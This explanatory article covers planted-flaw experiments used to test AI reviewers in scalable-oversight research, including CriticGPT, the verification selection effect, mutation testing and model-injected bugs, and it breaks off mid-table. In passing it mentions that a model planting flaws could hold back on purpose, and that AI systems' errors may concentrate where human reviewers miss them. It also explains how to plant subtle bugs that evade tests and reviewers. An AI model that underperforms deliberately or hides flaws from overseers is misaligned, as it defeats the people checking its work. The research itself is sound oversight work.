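# Subtle flaws planted by strong AI models as stand-ins for superhuman errors

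## How planted-flaw experiments work and why human verification limits them

A planted flaw is an error that someone deliberately puts into a piece of work so that experimenters know it is there. The work may be a computer program, a mathematical argument, a scientific paper or a chatbot's answer. The inserter (a person or an AI model) plants the flaw. The reviewer (a person, a model or a team) looks for it without knowing where it is and usually writes a critique describing what is wrong with the work. The experimenters then compare the critique with their record of the flaw and count a catch or a miss.

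Planted flaws were used to test people before they were used with AI. Software testers in the 1970s seeded programs with known bugs and used the share they missed to estimate how many real bugs remained. Medical editors have also tested their reviewers this way. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal gave 607 reviewers three published trial reports to which it had added nine major errors. The reviewers found 2.6 on average.

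AI researchers use planted flaws mostly in work on scalable oversight, which develops methods meant to let people, or weaker models that people trust, judge the work of more capable systems. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, lists methods that include critiques written by a model, debate, in which two AI agents argue in front of a judge, and prover-verifier games, in which a strong model has to write solutions that a weaker one can check. All of these methods need to be tested, and the tests are hardest to build for the errors of most concern, which are superhuman ones. A superhuman error in the weak sense is one that qualified people cannot find, and in the strong sense it is one they cannot recognise even when someone explains it to them. Human experimenters will have trouble collecting examples of either kind.

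### Why the flaws have to be known in advance

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike (2023), then a researcher at OpenAI, said that a good test task should come from the real world, be too hard for people to evaluate without help, and have a known right answer. These requirements are hard to meet together, because normally nobody knows the right answer to a real task that people cannot evaluate.

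He got around this by creating an answer key through planted flaws. The experimenters take a real question someone asked a chatbot, along with the response, and introduce a flaw into the response. They then have two versions and know which is worse. In a randomised trial, each evaluator sees only one version, with or without an AI assistant, and has to decide whether it is the flawed one or, preferably, locate the flaw. If evaluators with the assistant find more of the planted flaws than those without it, the assistant helps.

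The design depends on errors being easier to confirm than to find. Confirming a flaw means establishing that it is a real error, regardless of who found it or how. Leike's example is a bug in a large program. Finding it may take a very long search, but checking it is much easier once somebody names the line and an input on which the program fails. The reviewer has to find the flaw, while the experimenters only have to confirm it because the inserter gives them its location.

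One could instead compare a reviewer's verdicts with experts'. As Leike pointed out, this works only on tasks with experts we can trust, and experts miss things too.

Planting known flaws lets researchers measure a reviewer's recall, the share of the flaws it catches, but not its precision, the share of its complaints that are correct. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. But the best also made 512 comments, most of which were not about the planted errors. Some of these extra comments may be right, since the original papers surely had faults of their own, but nobody checked them. Litvak acknowledges this, and also acknowledges not having verified all 100 planted errors by hand.

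### CriticGPT: people as inserters

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) carried out this idea at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, using paid contractors to insert the flaws. The models are long out of date, but the procedure is still the natural baseline for all later work because it uses human inserters about as carefully as possible.

McAleese and colleagues wanted to address a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it further. If the raters cannot see what is wrong with an answer, they reward it anyway. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) had reported that people find flaws in summaries much more often when they can read a model's critique. The team wanted the same for code, so it trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to critique programs that ChatGPT had written.

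Most of the training data came from a step called tampering. A contractor received a real question and the code ChatGPT had written in reply, mostly in Python. The contractor edited the code to introduce a subtle bug, then explained the bug as if they had just caught it in a code review. Finally, to check that the bug was hard to find, the contractor was supposed to verify that a critic model missed it in at least one of three attempts.

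The team did not strictly enforce this last rule, which was already lenient. If a critic catches a given bug with probability p on each independent attempt, the bug passes the check with probability 1 − p³. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes seven times in eight, and even one that it catches nine times in ten passes 27% of the time. So the check removes blatant bugs and lets most others through. Still, McAleese and colleagues report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the critics and the researchers. They also replaced the contractors' critic twice, so the contractors wrote many of the later bugs to fool an early CriticGPT instead of ChatGPT.

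After tampering with the code, the same contractor compared four critiques of it, three from models and one assembled from the contractor's own description of the bug. The central measure, critique-bug inclusion, was whether a critique pointed out the bug that the contractor had described beforehand. Contractors rated this from 1 (definitely missed) to 7 (definitely included). They also rated how comprehensive each critique was, whether it contained nitpicks or made-up bugs, and how good it was overall.

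Critique-bug inclusion is useful because it is a narrow question, and contractors agreed on it more than on the other ratings. Without a reference bug, they may be unable to check an obscure claim in a critique or notice an important problem that it leaves out. Many ordinary answers also contain no serious error. Critics trained only on untampered code did much worse in automated evaluations, on both planted and natural errors. The team suspects that noisier ratings were the cause.

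A reviewer could learn to detect planted flaws from signs of editing, such as a break in the style of the surrounding code, rather than by recognizing the error. A member of Leike's audience had raised this worry. McAleese and colleagues looked for such signs by training discriminators, models that read a piece of code and predict whether anyone has tampered with it. Small discriminators did poorly on an evenly balanced set, and accuracy rose smoothly with model size. The researchers took this to confirm that there was no trivial way to detect the insertions.

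That seems right, though the rise with size is ambiguous. Larger models may understand the bugs better or may detect fainter traces of editing, and the curve would look much the same either way. But a critique has to describe the bug to score, so a trace of editing could only tell the critic where to look. Critics also caught the planted bug about 54% of the time in the tenth of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, so they cannot have been relying only on what the discriminator had learned.

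CriticGPT and an ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt both caught substantially more planted bugs than human contractors did, and contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The contractors reviewing the code reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about fifty minutes per example. The CriticGPT paper attributes their lower catch rate first to shorter reviews, then to gaps in knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for example), and then to the difficulty of some bugs. It adds that some people could surely outperform these models, but that the contractors were representative of those whose ratings OpenAI used in training. By a naive extrapolation, ordinary ChatGPT would have needed about thirty times the pre-training compute to match CriticGPT's catch rate.

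The team also tested on natural errors, which a model makes while trying to do the task properly. These came from ChatGPT answers that a contractor had marked down during routine work, noting a clear problem. The margin was thinner here, with contractors preferring CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. The 63% figure that people quote from this work can therefore refer to either comparison. The paper's abstract gives the one with humans, while OpenAI's summary, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives the one with ChatGPT. Critiques from a contractor working with CriticGPT beat those from a contractor alone 60.4% of the time, and contained fewer made-up bugs than CriticGPT's unaided critiques.

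### The case for letting models do the planting

McAleese and colleagues call it a key issue that the planted bugs were distributed quite differently from the errors language models naturally make. The planted bugs were, on average, more severe and harder for people to catch. Because of this mismatch, CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that contractors seldom planted, until the team added a search procedure that lengthened its critiques. At that earlier stage, its performance relative to ChatGPT was also better on planted bugs than on natural ones, so testing it only on planted bugs would have overstated its ability.

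As a remedy, they suggested training models to do the tampering, but left the experiment to others. They thought a model's deliberate mistakes would quite plausibly be closer to the errors that the assistant makes by accident.

Leike had already mentioned AI inserters in his talk, for a different reason. He wanted flaws that people would have a hard time detecting, and people are not especially good at inventing those. He conceded that some of the flaws humans planted in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries were not difficult to find. Asked how strong the inserter should be, Leike answered that it should be about as strong as the model that assists the reviewer. If the same model plants the flaw and later helps look for it, one can be fairly sure that it has the knowledge needed to find the flaw. A miss then suggests a failure to get that knowledge out of the model. The drawback is that the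 model may recognise its own work. A reviewer could ask the assistant whether a text looks like what an assistant writes when asked for a flaw, and a correct answer would not show that the assistant can find errors.

Researchers who use models to insert flaws can hope that the flaws will resemble natural errors and that they will be harder to detect than any a person could devise. A model could achieve one without the other. There is already some reason to doubt the first. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI review systems on contradictions that a language model had written into scientific papers, and separately on real mistakes. Every system did worse on the real mistakes. The paper warns that the generated contradictions might contain unnatural wording that made them easier to recognise, although the two sets may differ in other ways too.

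### The verification selection effect

Even if a model planted errors that were perfectly natural and very hard to detect, somebody would still have to confirm that each one was an error before it could count in the experiment. Errors that nobody could confirm would be left out.

Only flaws that someone can confirm enter these experiments, and the resulting bias is the verification selection effect. This filter is easy to overlook when humans insert the flaws, because a contractor who plants a bug and explains it already understands it. The filter was stricter for the natural errors in the CriticGPT study, since a person had found each one, not just confirmed it. The filter is easier to notice when a model inserts the flaws, because the model may claim to have planted one that nobody on the team can identify, and a careful team discards that item.

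It can be written down exactly. Take all the flaws one would like a reviewer to catch. Let c be the share of them that the experimenters can confirm, a the reviewer's catch rate on those, and b the catch rate on the rest. Then

overall catch rate = c × a + (1 − c) × b

The experiment measures a. It yields no information about b, since no flaw of that kind got in.

In a hypothetical experiment, 70% of the flaws are confirmable, and the reviewer catches 80% of those. The confirmable flaws contribute 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to the overall catch rate. The other 30% contribute between 0, if the reviewer misses them all, and 0.30, if the reviewer catches them all. The overall rate is therefore between 56% and 86%, and the data can't narrow that range. Reporting 80% as the reviewer's overall catch rate assumes that the reviewer catches unconfirmable flaws at the same rate as confirmable ones.

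Statisticians face the same problem with missing data. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) uses the law of total probability to show that when outcomes are missing and one assumes nothing about why, the range of possible answers is as wide as the missing share, which is 30 percentage points in the example. A bigger experiment, even one with ten thousand confirmable flaws, would estimate the 80% more precisely but would not narrow that range.

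The next table keeps the 80% and varies the confirmable share. All the numbers are again invented.

| Share of flaws that people can confirm | Possible overall catch rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 90% | 72% to 82% |
| 70% | 56% to 86% |
| 50% | 40% to 90% |
| 30% | 24% to 94% |

The range narrows if we assume that unconfirmable flaws are no easier to catch than confirmable ones. Then b is at most 80%, and the range in the 70% case shrinks to between 56% and 80%. The assumption is reasonable for human reviewers, because a person who cannot follow an error when somebody explains it is unlikely to have spotted it alone. It is less reasonable for AI reviewers, since a strong model might detect an error and still be unable to explain it to anyone.

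Another problem is that c is usually unknown. If a model makes 100 attempts at planting a flaw and people confirm 70 of them, the remaining 30 are some mixture of real flaws that nobody could confirm and harmless edits. A reviewer who catches 56 of the 70 has a catch rate of 80% if all 30 are harmless, and between 56% and 86% if all 30 are real, depending on how many of those the reviewer also catches. The limits of 56% and 86% hold for that batch whatever the mixture, but they apply only to the flaws this model tried to plant. We can't tell from the batch what share of the errors in a future AI system's work people could confirm.

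This share could be low. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which concerns AI systems that do safety research, argues that optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. If people correct the errors they notice and reward what looks fine, the errors that remain are the ones they missed. The paper adds that such systems may rely on arguments that humans cannot evaluate. Those conditions would correspond to the rows near the bottom of the table, where a reviewer's excellent score on planted flaws is almost no evidence of how well they catch flaws overall.

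Worse, if a reviewer flags a real error that nobody can confirm, the comment counts as a false alarm or, at best, an open question. OpenAI's later work on code review ran into a mild form of this problem. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe CriticGPT as unsuitable for practical deployment and test its successor on problems that people had already identified. They note that if the reviewer reports something new when given more time to think, such a test cannot show whether the report is correct without further human input.

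Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias. Doctors recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only to men whose blood level of a certain protein exceeds a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so, as *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains, there is little information on whether the men below the threshold have cancer. Leaving the unverified men out makes the blood test look more sensitive than it is, according to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*. The parallel is imperfect because the result of the blood test itself determines who gets a biopsy, which fixes the direction of the bias. In a planted-flaw experiment, flaws are included only if people can confirm them, which makes the reviewer look better only if those flaws are also easier to catch. They probably are, at least when the reviewers are people.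 CriticGPT's one-in-three check selected in the opposite direction by removing bugs that a critic always caught, and the net effect of the two selections on the published catch rates is unknown.

People can confirm some errors that they would not find unaided. In the CriticGPT study, a critic model reviewed ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that a first contractor had rated flawless. Where the critic claimed to have found a problem, a second contractor read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, second contractors marked answers down that far only 6% of the time. The critics did not help significantly on a harder test, in which people had to tell passing from failing solutions to competition problems. An experiment can therefore include errors that are superhuman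 in the weak sense, provided that somebody explains them well enough, but not errors that are superhuman in the strong sense, so long as confirmation means that a person reads the explanation and agrees.

When a model plants the flaw, no person has to think of it. But experimenters are still limited to flaws they understand well enough to confirm, unless they can confirm them another way, such as by running the program or checking a formal proof. How far this is possible depends on the kind of flaw.

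## What has to be confirmed when a model plants the flaw

Suppose experimenters give a model a working program and ask it to plant a subtle bug. The model returns an edited program with a note describing the bug. Experimenters who rely on the note accept five claims at once:

- The flaw is real.
- The flaw matters.
- The flaw is hard to find.
- The flaw is the only change the inserter made.
- The flaw is the best the inserter could do.

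This list is this text's own analysis, and so is the division of flaws into four levels of verifiability further on.

### What goes wrong when a claim is false

An edit can change a program's text without changing what the program does. Software testers face this problem in mutation testing, where they make small deliberate changes to a program and check whether its tests fail. They call the changed programs mutants, and a mutant that behaves exactly like the original is an equivalent mutant. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) puts the share of equivalent mutants in real-world software development at 4% to 39%. No general method can identify them all, because the question of whether two programs behave alike is undecidable (*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, 2025), meaning that no procedure answers it correctly for every pair.

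If experimenters count a harmless edit as a planted flaw, a reviewer who rightly finds nothing wrong is marked as missing a flaw. Let e be the share of supposed flaws that are harmless, and a the reviewer's catch rate on the real ones. If the reviewer never complains about harmless edits, the measured catch rate is a × (1 − e). With a = 80% and e = 20%, that is 64%. A model that often makes harmless edits will therefore seem to plant flaws that are harder to catch than other models' flaws. Training a reviewer on such items also rewards it for making up complaints.

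Asking a model whether a flaw is real isn't enough to confirm it. In *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging* (2025), a model declared 1,341 mutants equivalent to the original code, but tests caught 599 of them, so at least 599 of those verdicts (about 45%) were wrong. The model was dismissing real flaws as harmless, but a model that plants flaws has to make the same judgement about its own edits.

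A flaw can also be real and not worth reporting. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) asked language models to plant bugs in short Python functions that would get past a small set of tests. They then ran a much larger hidden set. The best inserter, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced 65 edits that passed both sets. One of the researchers checked these by hand and judged that 49 were real bugs, six didn't change the function's behaviour, three gave wrong results only on inputs that the task had ruled out, and seven exploited gaps in the task description. For example, one task asked for a function that merges three dictionaries but didn't say which value to keep when a key appears twice. A reviewer who doesn't report the edits in the last two groups has arguably done nothing wrong. No second person checked these labels, so the counts are approximate.

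Larger samples on severity exist, but they cover flaws that a model found rather than planted. The AI company Anthropic reported in 2026 on 1,752 software vulnerabilities that its model Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were that severe. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* cites a security vendor's count of 27 published findings, in which the model misjudged the severity of 14 and overstated it in 13 of those. It rated one flaw critical that the maintainers rated low, because an attacker would already have needed a privileged internal credential to use it. Facts like that are hard to learn from source code. The model did better in an earlier check. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and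 colleagues, 2026) reported that experts agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. If a model overrates the flaws it plants, experimenters may end up measuring how well reviewers catch minor flaws, which is poor evidence of how well they catch serious ones.

Asking for a subtle flaw doesn't guarantee one either. Kiele and colleagues' prompts asked for subtle bugs, and the team measured subtlety by the share of hidden tests that the buggy code failed. The median was roughly 10% to 30% when the models had seen the small test set, and much the same when they had not. It was unclear whether these bugs were any subtler than those from a tool that edits code by fixed rules. This measure is only a rough guide to how hard a bug is for a reader to spot, since a glaring mistake in a rarely used part of a program causes few tests to fail.

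Models are poor at judging which exam questions people find hard. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, had more than 20 models rate the difficulty of questions that real students had already answered. The average rank correlation with the students' results was 0.28, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. GPT-5 reached 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. The advanced models tended to underestimate how hard the questions were for students. Newer models may do better, and these results may not carry over from exam questions to bugs, but a model's prediction that people will miss the flaw it planted should not count for much. If the flaws are easy, a high catch rate will wrongly suggest that reviewers can catch subtle errors. Experimenters can check the difficulty by trying the flaws on reviewers, preferably not the ones they mean to test,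 because keeping only the flaws a reviewer missed would determine that reviewer's score in advance.

Whoever uses a planted flaw also has to check what else the inserter changed. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) gave models short programs with small bugs to repair. For one bug that needed a change to a single line, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, and the result passed the same tests as the one-line repair. Explicitly telling models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess by about a third. Zhu and colleagues made their bugs by fixed rules instead of having a model write them because they needed to know the smallest possible repair.

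These were repairs, but a model that rewrites a whole function to fix one line may do the same when asked to break one. The extra edits can show a reviewer where to look, and they can accidentally introduce a second error. If a reviewer reports the second error, the report is counted as a false alarm. If a test fails because of it, the failure may seem to confirm the flaw that the inserter recorded. The risk grows with repeated editing. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), frontier models had corrupted an average of a quarter of a document's content after 20 interactions.

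Comparing the edited version with the original shows every change, so this claim is the easiest to check. If the inserter writes the whole work from scratch, there is no original to compare, and the claim can't be checked. The comparison also doesn't show that the original was free of flaws. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest in which AI systems searched real software for planted vulnerabilities. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and 18 that nobody had planted.

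Finally, the planted flaw may not be the best the model can produce. On one set of 164 programming tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro planted a bug that passed the small test set but failed the hidden one in 12.2% of cases. When Kiele and colleagues showed it the small test set, the rate rose to 87.8%. When they instead gave it up to two retries with feedback on what had gone wrong, the rate was 83.5%, and with both it was 98.2%. Anyone who had stopped at the first prompt would have badly underestimated the model. This error matters most when experimenters want to conclude that a reviewer can catch whatever a certain model might plant. They may have tested the reviewer only on flaws that fall short of the model's best, and a model could even hold back on purpose.

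### A bug that stood for years

Binary search is a method for finding an item in a sorted list. The program looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the item, and repeats this with what is left. It keeps two positions, low and high, that mark the ends of the remaining stretch, and computes the middle as

mid = (low + high) / 2

The formula (low + high) / 2 is mathematically correct. But many programs store such numbers in 32 bits, one of which holds the sign, so the largest possible value is 2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647. A larger sum typically wraps round to a negative number, which amounts to subtracting 2³². If low is 1.5 billion and high is 1.6 billion, the sum should be 3.1 billion, but the program gets 3,100,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = −1,194,967,296. Half of that is −597,483,648, so the program looks for an entry at a negative position, which doesn't exist.

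In *Extra, Extra*, Joshua Bloch (2006) wrote that this bug had been in his binary search in Java's standard library for about nine years when it broke someone's program. The same bug went undetected for two decades in *Programming Pearls*, a well-known book by Jon Bentley, who had proved his version correct and tested it. Bentley described the line as setting the middle to the average of the two ends, but it doesn't do that for large numbers.

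If someone picked low and high at random from all the non-negative values the integer type can hold, the sum would overflow about half the time. But the bug was hard to find because people test a binary search on whole lists, and nobody was testing lists long enough to trigger it. The line never fails on a list with fewer than about a billion entries, a size Bloch remarks was inconceivable in the 1980s. Even on a longer list, the program fails only if the search moves far enough towards the upper end.

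### Four levels of verifiability

The same bug can stand at different levels, depending on who looks at it and what they have to hand.

| Level | The midpoint overflow at this level | Who could plant a flaw like this |
|---|---|---|
| People find it unaided | A programmer who has heard of the bug reads the line | Human inserters, easily |
| People miss it but recognise it once someone explains it | Programmers before 2006 read the line, then see the sum worked out | Human inserters, with effort; a stronger inserter perhaps far more often |
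| Only a mechanical check confirms it | Someone who cannot follow the arithmetic runs the search on a huge list, and it crashes | Human inserters in special cases; a stronger inserter perhaps routinely |
| No available check confirms it | Nobody can follow the arithmetic, and no computer can hold a list that long | Perhaps a stronger inserter, but nobody could tell |

The last two rows take some imagination, because the arithmetic is easy. For a more complicated flaw they would be quite realistic.

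Flaws planted by people mostly fall in the first two rows, since people normally understand the flaws they plant. A specialist can plant a flaw that other specialists can follow but people outside the field cannot. With tools, people can also plant flaws they don't understand, for instance by making random edits and keeping any that break a test. Cryptographers have also designed backdoors that no practical test can detect without a secret key.

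A stronger inserter might first add many more flaws that people miss but recognise when someone explains them. Models can already find bugs of this kind. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. That bug also depended on 32-bit numbers wrapping round. A model that can find such a bug can probably plant one, although finding and planting are different skills.

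The more interesting addition would be flaws that a mechanical check confirms but that people cannot recognise even with an explanation, which makes them superhuman in the strong sense. With such a check, the verification selection effect removes only the last row of the table instead of the last two.

However, a mechanical check does not replace human judgement. The 49 bugs that Kiele and colleagues' reviewer recognised had passed every hidden test. In his own account, Bloch suggested a corrected line of code for C and C++, then added a note about twenty months later that a reader had found a fault in it. The C standard did not guarantee that the line would work. A programmer could run it on a given computer and get the right answer every time, so they would have to read the standard to confirm the flaw.

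### Why confirming can be much easier than finding

The bug in Leike's example came with a witness, which is evidence that makes a flaw easy to confirm. Computer scientists use the word in a similar sense for evidence that an answer is right. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes certifying algorithms, which produce a witness along with each answer. A separate checker takes the input, the answer and the witness, and accepts the answer only if the witness proves it correct.

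One example is the extended Euclidean algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 30 and 42, it returns 6, together with the numbers 3 and −2 as a witness. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 30 and 42, and that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 also divides the left-hand side of that equation, and therefore divides 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6. The checker can confirm the answer with a few multiplications and divisions, without trusting the algorithm.

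For a bug, the witness is usually an input on which the program gives a wrong result, such as a failing test. Write P(x) for what the program returns on input x, and S(x) for what it should return. Then

the program is wrong if P(x) ≠ S(x) for some x.

One such x is enough. For the midpoint line, the two numbers 1.5 billion and 1.6 billion will do.

Some kinds of flaw can be checked especially reliably. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on errors in how programs use memory, partly because a tool called Address Sanitizer detects them while the program runs. They say that the tool perfectly separates real bugs from imagined ones, and that all 112 bugs an earlier model found in the Firefox browser were real. When a report comes without proof of the flaw, someone has to check it. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, describes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) how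 junk reports led the project to close its bug bounty that February. Reports have since improved, but there are also more of them.

Experience with software is weaker evidence than it looks that a real bug is nearly always easy to confirm once somebody points it out, because people would seldom learn of a bug that nobody could confirm. It would be more informative to measure how much time and expertise confirmation takes as the bugs get harder, and whether that grows steeply.

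### Why the absence of other flaws is harder to show

To show that a program has no flaw, one has to establish that

P(x) = S(x) for every x.

A single input can refute the claim that a program is correct but cannot prove it. A series of articles on the Communications of the ACM website illustrated this with a quiz on binary search. To reject an incorrect version, readers needed only one case in which the program failed. For a version that was meant to be correct, they had to look for an argument that it was correct.

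Trying every input is rarely possible. A function of two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need about 585 years. Sometimes a short argument is enough. One of Bloch's corrections is mid = low + (high − low) / 2. Since low is at least 0 and no larger than high, the difference cannot exceed high and the result must lie between low and high, so nothing overflows. But somebody has to find such an argument for each program, and it covers only the errors they thought of. Bentley's proof, for example, missed the overflow that Bloch corrected.

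A problem from mathematics shows how much larger a proof that something doesn't exist can be than a proof that it does. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, asked whether the whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². As *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) recounts, this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825. A list that assigns each number to a group is enough to prove the first fact, and at one bit per number it fits in less than a kilobyte. The proof that no such list exists for 7,825 took up almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues compressed it to 68 gigabytes, and a shorter proof may exist, but nobody has one comparable in size to the list.

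A short, easily checked proof can sometimes show that something is absent. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) gives the example of a program that decides whether a network can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. If it can, the program describes such a drawing. If it can't, the program identifies a part of the network that makes the drawing impossible, which is also easy to check. Mathematicians had to discover that such a part always exists in these cases. There is no comparable result for programs in general. Because program equivalence is undecidable, for any given formal system there are pairs of programs that behave identically but can't be proved to do so in that system.

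An inserter can therefore use a witness to support the claim that its flaw is real, but usually not the claim that the work contains no other flaw. It is similarly hard to confirm that the flaw is the best the inserter could produce, since a better flaw would refute this and finding any number of worse ones doesn't rule out a better one.

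## Bugs confirmed by running tests

The simplest evidence of a bug is a failing test. A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the programmer expects. If a test passed before a model edited the program and fails afterwards, the edit broke something. Researchers can confirm this without reading the model's description of the bug.

### From working code to a confirmed bug

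Suppose an online shop ships orders free of charge from 50 dollars upwards. Its program contains the condition

total >= 50

and comes with three tests, for orders of 20, 50 and 80 dollars. The experimenters run the tests on the original program, and all three pass. Then they ask a model to plant a bug, and it changes the condition to total > 50. On the second run, the tests for 20 and 80 dollars still pass, but the one for 50 dollars fails because the program now charges for shipping. The experimenters accept the bug and keep the failing test as a witness.

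If the model had written `not (total < 50)` instead, the program would have behaved as before, all three tests would have passed, and the experimenters would have been right to reject the edit. But if the shop's programmers had never written the 50-dollar test, `total > 50` would have passed too, and the experimenters would have rejected a real bug. They can't distinguish the two cases using only the test results.

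Running one test before and after the edit can have four outcomes.

| Original program | Edited program | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | The edit broke something that the test checks |
| Passes | Passes | The edit is harmless, or the test doesn't reach the bug |
| Fails | Fails | The test or the original program is faulty, so the result is no evidence about the edit |
| Fails | Passes | The edit repaired something, or the test demands the wrong result |

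Running a test on the original program first matters because tests are often wrong, especially if a model wrote them. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), researchers had a language model write extra tests for programming tasks with a known correct solution. They ran the tests on that solution, and of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. Anyone who had run these tests only on an edited program would have confirmed bugs that didn't exist.

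Some tests also fail occasionally even when the code is correct, for example because they depend on timing. If a program has 200 tests and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing at random, at least one will fail on about 18% of runs. Experimenters who accept an edit as a bug after a single failure would therefore accept about 18% of harmless edits. If they require at least two failures, the share drops below 2%. They can also repeat the run.

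Getting a project's tests to run can be most of the work. *SWE-smith* (2025), a toolkit for producing bugs in bulk, first sets up a working copy of each project with passing tests, then adds bugs.

### Mutation testing and LAVA

In mutation testing, which goes back to work by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward in 1978, software testers also change a program and run its tests, but they do it to judge the tests instead of the program. A change that no test catches reveals a gap in the tests, unless it is an "equivalent mutant", which leaves the program's behavior the same, so someone has to check which uncaught changes are equivalent.

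Experimenters who plant flaws can discard all the edits that pass every test, without checking which of them are real bugs. This solves the equivalent-mutant problem, because an edit that reliably breaks a test must have changed the program's behaviour. But it also discards every real bug that the tests don't catch. In Kiele and colleagues' experiment, it would have discarded 49 real bugs.

One way around this is to create each bug together with an input that triggers it. LAVA, a 2016 system that automatically adds security vulnerabilities to existing programs, does this. It predates today's language models and makes its edits by fixed procedures. Dolan-Gavitt, Kirda and colleagues explain in *LAVA* that bug-finding tools were hard to evaluate because too little software had known bugs and inputs that trigger them. Normal inputs are extremely unlikely to set off a LAVA bug.

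Team member moyix (2016) listed the requirements for injected bugs in *How to add a million bugs to a program*. They should be easy to produce in large numbers, occur throughout a program's run, and be part of its normal flow of control and data. Each should come with an input that proves it exists. Only a small fraction of inputs should trigger it, since anyone could discover a more common bug just by running the program. For instance, if a bug appears only when four particular bytes of the input have one particular value, a random input has a one in 2³² chance of triggering it, or about one in 4.3 billion. At a thousand random inputs per second, hitting it would take about 50 days on average. Experimenters can confirm the bug in a single run by using the stored input.

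CIO's *The truth about bug finders* (2016) reports research in which popular bug finders caught only about 2% of vulnerabilities. The article describes these as the vulnerabilities "lurking in software code", but LAVA can measure the detection rate only for vulnerabilities it has injected. Natural ones may be easier or harder to find.

### Filtering bugs in bulk

Language models can plant more varied bugs than fixed procedures can, but many of their bugs are unusable. *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with an older collection of bugs planted by GPT-4. More than half of the collection's buggy Python programs (832 of 1,414) were not valid Python. In some cases, a comment or variable name written by GPT-4 revealed the bug.

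Szalontai and colleagues' own collection, MegaBugFix, contains 12,629 buggy Python programs. They had noticed that models often return a program unchanged when asked to rewrite it with a bug, so they trained a model to write only a diff, a list of the lines to delete and insert. They trained it on 10,310 pairs of programs from coding exercises, each pair made up of a wrong solution and a similar correct one submitted by the same person.

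The team then had this model produce ten diffs for each of 3,438 correct programs, which came with tests. They discarded a result if it

- was not valid Python;
- was identical to the original or to another result;
- had less than 80% of its text in common with the original;
- passed all the tests.

About 37% of the 34,380 results survived. The other 63% include an unknown number of real bugs that the tests missed. The team had also selected against such bugs earlier, by stopping the injector's training as soon as more of its edits began to pass all the tests on a separate set of programs. That rule makes sense for breaking as many programs as possible, but it's the wrong one for producing bugs that are hard to detect.

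The surviving edits are mostly small. The median edit touches three lines, and the median program has about ten. Thirteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, repaired fewer of these programs than of those in three older collections. Szalontai and colleagues attribute this to the realistic training data, or to the size and variety of the collection. The programs themselves may also be harder to work with, since more than a quarter come from a set of data science tasks. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so the scores don't show that the bugs would be hard for a frontier model to fix.

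### Hiding the bug from the tests that confirm it

Running the failing test would reveal the bug, so experimenters have to withhold the test from reviewers and remove any sign of it from the program they hand over.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, also have a model do this. They aim to train a model to repair software without human help. They use Code World Model, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, both as an injector, which plants a bug in a real software project, and as a solver, which tries to repair it. Reinforcement learning improves the model in both roles at once.

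The injector receives a copy of the project with the necessary software installed, but no information about the project's tests, so it has to work out how to run them. It then submits five files, which Wei and colleagues collectively call a bug artifact.

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| Test script | The commands that run the chosen tests |
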